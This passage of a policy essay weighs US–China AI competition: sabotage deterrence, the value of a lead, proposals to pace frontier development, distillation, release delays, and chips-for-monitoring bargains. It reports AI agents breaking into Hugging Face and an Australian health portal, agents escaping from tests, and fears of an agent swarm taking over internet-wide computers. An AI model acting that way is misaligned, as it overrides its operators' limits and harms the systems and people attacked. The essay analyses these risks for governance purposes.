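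Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that poor intelligence could provoke a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries that danger and that clear warnings would reduce it. Their reply is partly right, but it assumes that the victim understands the warning. Faults are common in large training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Engineers could mistake quiet sabotage for a faulty cable, or an ordinary fault for sabotage. They could also mistake an AI agent that had escaped from a test for a foreign attack.

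Rehman and colleagues also point out that a government that stops voluntarily loses its project, which is all it would lose to sabotage. Suppose the finished project is worth 100 and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time. Carrying on is still worth 20 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. Successful sabotage would have to do at least another 25 of damage to deter the government, and that brings the parties closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage is useful even if it fails to deter, because protecting the project diverts money from research and shows other governments what the developer intends. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, but it gives less support to the claim that MAIM would keep the peace.

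The historical examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* are the sabotage of German nuclear work in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The attackers were either already at war with their targets or much stronger than them. There is no comparable example between two nuclear-armed great powers at peace.

### Dangers that a lead over China leaves in place

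Being ahead of China does not make American models obey their operators. In 2026, agents from a leading American company broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal, and making Chinese models weaker would not have prevented this.

A larger lead over China would not remove the pressure to cut corners either, because American companies also race each other. Brundage reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. He also found that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. More efficient testing could explain some of that change, but Brundage doubts that it explains all of it, since companies were still releasing models with problems they could easily have found.

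Speed is also risky once an army uses the models. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010. A better American system would not prevent this and might make it worse if commanders trusted it enough to stop checking its advice.

The other danger comes from third parties. Fearon thinks AI is more likely to give small groups weapons of mass destruction and powerful propaganda than to let one great power disarm another. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also expects AI to help modestly resourced groups with biological weapons, and warns that governments are dismantling safeguards that might stop them, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He objects more to deregulation than to leadership itself, and a country could screen these orders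 without giving up its lead.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, and most of the best ones are Chinese, so if the United States pulled further ahead of China, criminals would probably wait longer for a free model as good as today's best. But they would still get one, and faster American progress would also bring the next dangerous ability sooner.

### Whether there is a race to win

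Winning may be worth less than the 100 assumed in the example above. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, agree with The Cipher Brief that AI has no finish line, because armies will keep adding capabilities and rivals will keep copying them. A leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering or disabling the other country. They also think calling it a race helps to create one, because each side sees the other's investment as proof that it must hurry.

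If a lead lasts only a few months, winning might be worth 60 instead of 100. With a 15% chance of a catastrophe valued at −100, racing alone would then be worth 0.85 × 60 − 15 = 36, less than the 50 from joint restraint. Doubts about the value of winning can therefore make joint restraint more attractive than racing, just as fear of an accident can.

Arbel and Tokson's best evidence is how quickly ideas spread. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Yet Arbel and Tokson admit that the inventors of advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades. The American advantage in AI depends both on ideas, which competitors can copy, and on the machines that print the chips,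 which few can build.

The strongest argument that the AI race has a finish line is that AI could improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country that automated AI research could go from a small lead to superintelligence before its rivals caught up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Neither side can prove its case yet. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom the editors of Kreps and colleagues cite, describe five separate races between the two countries rather than one race or none.

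### When weakness is more dangerous

Jervis thought that arming provokes a rival in some cases but not all. He contrasted the security dilemma with cases like the 1930s, when concessions encouraged an aggressor that wanted much more than safety. American restraint could calm Beijing if it is mainly afraid, but could tempt it to attack Taiwan if it is mainly ambitious. Dodge and Hochberg are sure that it is ambitious, but the evidence fits either view, and Chinese leaders could be both afraid and ambitious.

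In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues against falling behind. He blames America's poor results in its war with Iran on obsolete forces and a shortage of AI-guided drones, and fears that similar weakness leaves Europe vulnerable to Russia. He considers proposals for a pause or an AI treaty unwise, largely because software is easy to hide. But most of his evidence concerns drones and factories, where China is ahead, so it does little to show that a lead in frontier models would deter anyone.

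Some evidence also suggests that a clear lead makes war less likely. The political scientist Stuart Bremer found in 1992 that, between 1816 and 1965, war between two states was less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. A state with no hope of catching up may see little point in a dangerous gamble. But Katzke and Futerman describe the opposite case, in which a rival tolerates a race only while it thinks it might win.

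Kreps offers a different reason to move fast. She thinks the long, uncertain period before AI reaches general human-level ability is the most dangerous, and that quicker progress could shorten it and help leaders predict each other's reactions. Her argument depends on rivals being able to watch that progress through published tests and visible computing sites, so it is a poor defence of a secret lead, such as the one Anthropic had while it was using Mythos internally.

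The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end the monopoly, but it did not become noticeably more cautious either. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb the following year.

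## Using a lead to negotiate or to slow down

The United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly to bargain. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks stalled.

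Some people think the United States could make better use of its lead in AI. In their view, American companies could slow down without losing the whole lead, or Washington could trade some of it for an agreement.

### How much room a lead gives

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of agents can do. He worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

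His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has begun to do. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The democracies' lead over China limits how much they can slow down in the second step. If they slow down by more than that, Amodei writes in a passage that Qian quotes, projects linked to the Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation.

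Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but the American lead is only about seven to nine months. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious.

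Qian objects on different grounds. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on NVIDIA's foreign sales.

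Qian thinks the trouble is partly psychological. People who fear losing to China treat six kinds of evidence as signs that it is catching up or already winning:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones.
- **Electricity.** China generates far more, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it.
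- **Data.** China's surveillance produces a great deal of raw data, whereas the latest training methods need specialised data that Chinese laboratories often have to buy.
- **Commercialisation**, or success in turning AI into products.
- **Use of open-weight models**, where Chinese developers are popular around the world.
- **Diffusion**, the spread of AI through factories, offices and public services.

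Qian thinks people often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. Qian seems right about all three. Diffusion matters more, because an army that adopts AI quickly can make up for slightly worse models. Astral Codex Ten also expects China to do best in applications. But this is a poor reason to refuse a slowdown at the frontier, because a slowdown would give American forces more time to adopt the models they already have.

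Qian's point about the missing number is harder to answer. A government that sincerely wanted a lead so that it could slow down could announce a rule in advance, such as slowing down whenever independent tests put the gap above nine months. Without such a rule, the government can treat each increase in its lead as a reason to seek a larger one.

### Why a follower slows when the leader slows

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk challenged this assumption in December 2026, concluding that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. This conclusion strengthens the case for regulating without a treaty.

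Hindustan Times compares Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese laboratories will have to wait longer for the models, methods and cheaper training data they gain by following them.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a useful distinction here. A laboratory with little compute can invent better methods than its richer rivals, replicate their inventions or train on their models' outputs. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking them. The founder of ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, apparently agrees. He banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, and according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap. (Another report said he wanted to avoid angering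 the White House.)

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose American laboratories slow to a fraction s of their normal pace, while a rival G months behind keeps going at that normal pace. The rival draws level after this many months:

G / (1 − s)

If American laboratories slow to half speed, Chinese laboratories need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. But the Chinese laboratories would be about 13 months behind if they had no American models to copy. If copying cannot take them past the American frontier, they must close that 13-month gap through their own work before they can overtake, which takes 26 months.

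In each case, safety researchers gain a delay equal to the gap, either seven months or 13. Thirteen months is just enough for Amodei's "extra year", but that figure is probably too high, because Epoch AI also notes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog later. If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is right that learning from American models is helpful but far from the main source of Chinese progress, the true figure is closer to seven.

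By this calculation, blocking distillation also looks less valuable for pacing than Amodei suggests. Blocking it might widen the measured gap to 13 months, but if Chinese laboratories would have stalled at the frontier anyway, the United States already had 13 months in which to slow down. Blocking distillation would still help, because the United States would no longer have to rely on their stalling.

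Recent delays in China offer some evidence, though their causes are hard to separate. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same article reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Moonshot has denied that distillation explained the performance of its last big model. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan says that measures against distillation will probably have the earlier effect, on updates to existing models, while the loss of rented chips will have a major effect on the large training runs behind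 new flagship models.

### Limits on compute or methods

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, a law restricts what American companies may use to build models. It might limit their compute or how far they can use AI to automate AI research. Chinese companies would face no such law but would still be short of chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that this would use up a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute shortens the lead by fewer months than people expect. If compute and methods together improve 15-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 12 months under the formula used earlier. That would fall to nine months if American companies gave up half their compute, and to six if they gave up three-quarters. Drafting would reduce each of these figures.

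The law's effect would depend heavily on whether the limit was proportional or fixed. A company that may use only half the chips it could afford can keep adding compute, so the delay stays at about the same number of months. Under a fixed ceiling, its compute would stop growing while Chinese companies kept adding more. If Chinese companies' compute doubled every year, they would close a 16-fold American lead in four years. If it grew fivefold a year, they would close it in about 21 months.

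Limits on methods are harder to assess. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how much such measures would delay two milestones, generously assuming that a waiting period applied to every small improvement.

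| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland also estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. American companies could take any of these measures without using up a seven-month lead, but none would gain them Amodei's extra year.

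The estimate for this scenario could be badly wrong if Chinese laboratories automated their research while American ones held back. A restriction on compute usually delays a laboratory by a number of months, whereas a rival with automated research might improve faster every month. China could also gain ground through an efficiency breakthrough. ChinaTalk doubts that such a breakthrough would favour China for long, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

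### Delayed releases

In the second scenario, American laboratories build models at full speed but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

The paper predicts that release delays would preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. Suppose American companies hold each finished model for two months before release, and Chinese laboratories match it seven months after release. The true gap is then nine months. If the companies hold models for six months longer, Chinese laboratories have nothing new to copy in that time, and the gap could grow towards 13 months, the lag they would have without any American help.

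The public might see the American lead shrink even if it had grown. If American companies released a model eight months after they finished training it, and a Chinese laboratory matched it five months later, the published gap would be five months instead of seven. Officials who watched only public rankings could conclude that the delay was making the United States lose the race. American companies would also lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

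The estimate depends on the companies keeping unreleased models out of Chinese hands. The delay would give spies more time to steal the weights, and it would be useless if they succeeded. The estimate would also be wrong if distillation matters less than ChinaTalk claims.

Even if the lead survived, delaying releases would leave one of the main dangers in place, because models can cause harm before they are released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, and the model that entered the Australian health portal was experimental. A company can also withhold a model from customers for six months while using it every day to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period is aimed at that internal use.

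### Bargaining from a lead

An agreement with China could give the United States years of extra time, while slowing down alone gives it only months. Noah Smith expects a comfortable American lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate. Anthropic claims more broadly that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules that govern it. The opposing view is that a country kept behind has more reason to refuse an agreement, because signing one would make its weakness permanent.

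Both views can be stated in one condition. Beijing prefers an agreement that freezes the present gap when:

F > p × W + (1 − p) × B

- **F** is the value to Beijing of the frozen position.
- **W** is the value of catching up.
- **B** is the value of racing and staying behind.
- **p** is Beijing's own estimate of its chance of catching up.

Let W be 100 and B be 0. If Beijing thinks it has an even chance of catching up, it will sign only if the frozen position, F, is worth more than 50. If a larger American lead reduces p, the chance of catching up, to 0.2, F only has to exceed 20, which is Smith's point. But a larger lead also lowers F. If F drops from 40 to 25, Beijing will accept an agreement it would have refused before, but if F drops to 15, it will still refuse.

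Beijing's public reaction to pacing was hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This reaction is unsurprising, since the plan includes tighter chip controls.

The best historical case for negotiating from strength is NATO's decision of December 1979. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 and offered to negotiate about them in the meantime. In formal talks that began in November 1981, the United States offered to cancel its missiles if Moscow scrapped its own, but Moscow refused. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators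 walked out. They returned to talks in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty on terms close to those his predecessors had rejected.

The deployment clearly gave Moscow a reason to bargain, but it did not work quickly and may not have worked without Gorbachev. NATO was also answering a Soviet advantage in this class of missile, not using a lead of its own, and it offered to give up every missile it was about to deploy. For AI, the equivalent would be to build large data centres while offering to limit them if China did the same. Trump has offered no such limit, and a lead of a few months could disappear during eight years of talks.

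Strategic arms talks fit the opposing view better. When Washington proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964, it had several times as many long-range missiles as Moscow, and the talks failed. The two countries began serious negotiations in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly matched the 1,054 American land-based missiles, and signed SALT I in 1972. By then a freeze no longer meant that Moscow would stay behind. But better satellites had also eased the dispute over inspections, so parity was not the only change.

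American strength helped in the part of those talks that covered missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had dismissed the idea of limiting them. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a new system, which supporters defended partly as a bargaining chip, and in 1972 both countries agreed to limit such defences.

The United States handled another lead less well. It was years ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, and the two sides never agreed on a ban during the SALT talks. The United States kept its lead and began deploying the missiles in 1970. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

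These cases suggest that a lead helps most when the leading country is willing to trade it away before its rival catches up. The US lead alone did not bring the Soviet Union to an agreement in 1946 or 1964.

### Chips in return for monitoring

Washington could also make an agreement more attractive by offering something that raises F, and chips are the obvious candidate.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states that could undermine the rules. The shared benefits might be subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash. An international body would set standards and send inspectors, and members would review each other. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware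 and software.

The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

O'Keefe would build the club around American allies and leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China joined, it would gain a secure supply of compute. China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress estimates in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Washington is trying to close both channels. In return for legal access, Beijing might accept a chip register and monitoring devices in the data centres that receive American chips.

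The United States could take back some of what it gave more easily than the rest.

| Offer | What China would gain | What the United States could do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips in other countries | Large training runs on the best hardware | Have access cut off at once, though China keeps any finished models |
| Chips sold to China | Capacity under Chinese control | Stop deliveries and support, but not recover the chips |
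| Use of American models | Advanced services without the cost of training | Have companies close the accounts |
| Lower tariffs | More export income | Restore the tariffs, at some cost to American buyers |
| Model weights | A complete copy of the model | Almost nothing |

O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a state leave the agreement with the compute and weights it had received. Rented chips are therefore the safest offer. Washington may already have the legal authority to make such an offer. Under the November rule, officials decide case by case which overseas data centres may serve large Chinese customers, and they could favour those that accept monitoring. However, the rule includes no such bargain, and the monitoring would not cover data centres in China that run on Huawei chips.

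Congress would have many reasons to object to selling China chips. Chhabra, of Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the biggest controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Selling chips would reduce the American lead immediately, while the safety benefits would depend on monitoring systems that engineers have not finished building. Chips sold for approved work would also free China's other chips for unmonitored work.

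Beijing might refuse for the opposite reason, that the offer would keep China dependent. It has already rejected the H200 for much the same reason. It could also doubt that the United States would keep its side of the deal. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments.

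Chinese companies may want the bargain more than their government does. Tencent's president has said that a shortage of compute will slow the training of its models, and smaller laboratories need to keep producing new models to raise money. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If it can, an American offer of chips will lose much of its appeal. Only a fifth of the memory maker CXMT's output of one important type of memory is usable so far, so Washington probably still has some time to make such an offer.

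The positions put the steps in different orders, though Amodei says his need not come strictly in sequence.

| Position | First | Next | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Place outside evaluators in AI companies | Limit the pace among democracies while keeping chip controls | Coordinate with China |
| Lifland | Pause AI research and development | Negotiate a slowdown with China | If talks fail, resume as slowly as possible without losing |
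| ChinaTalk | Regulate American companies without waiting for China | Combine limits on inputs with release delays if useful | Treat an agreement with China as optional |
| Negotiation from strength | Widen the American lead | Propose safeguards or limits to Beijing | Slow down together |
| O'Keefe | Agree on safety rules and chip controls with allies | Share benefits with states that join | Cut off states that break the rules |
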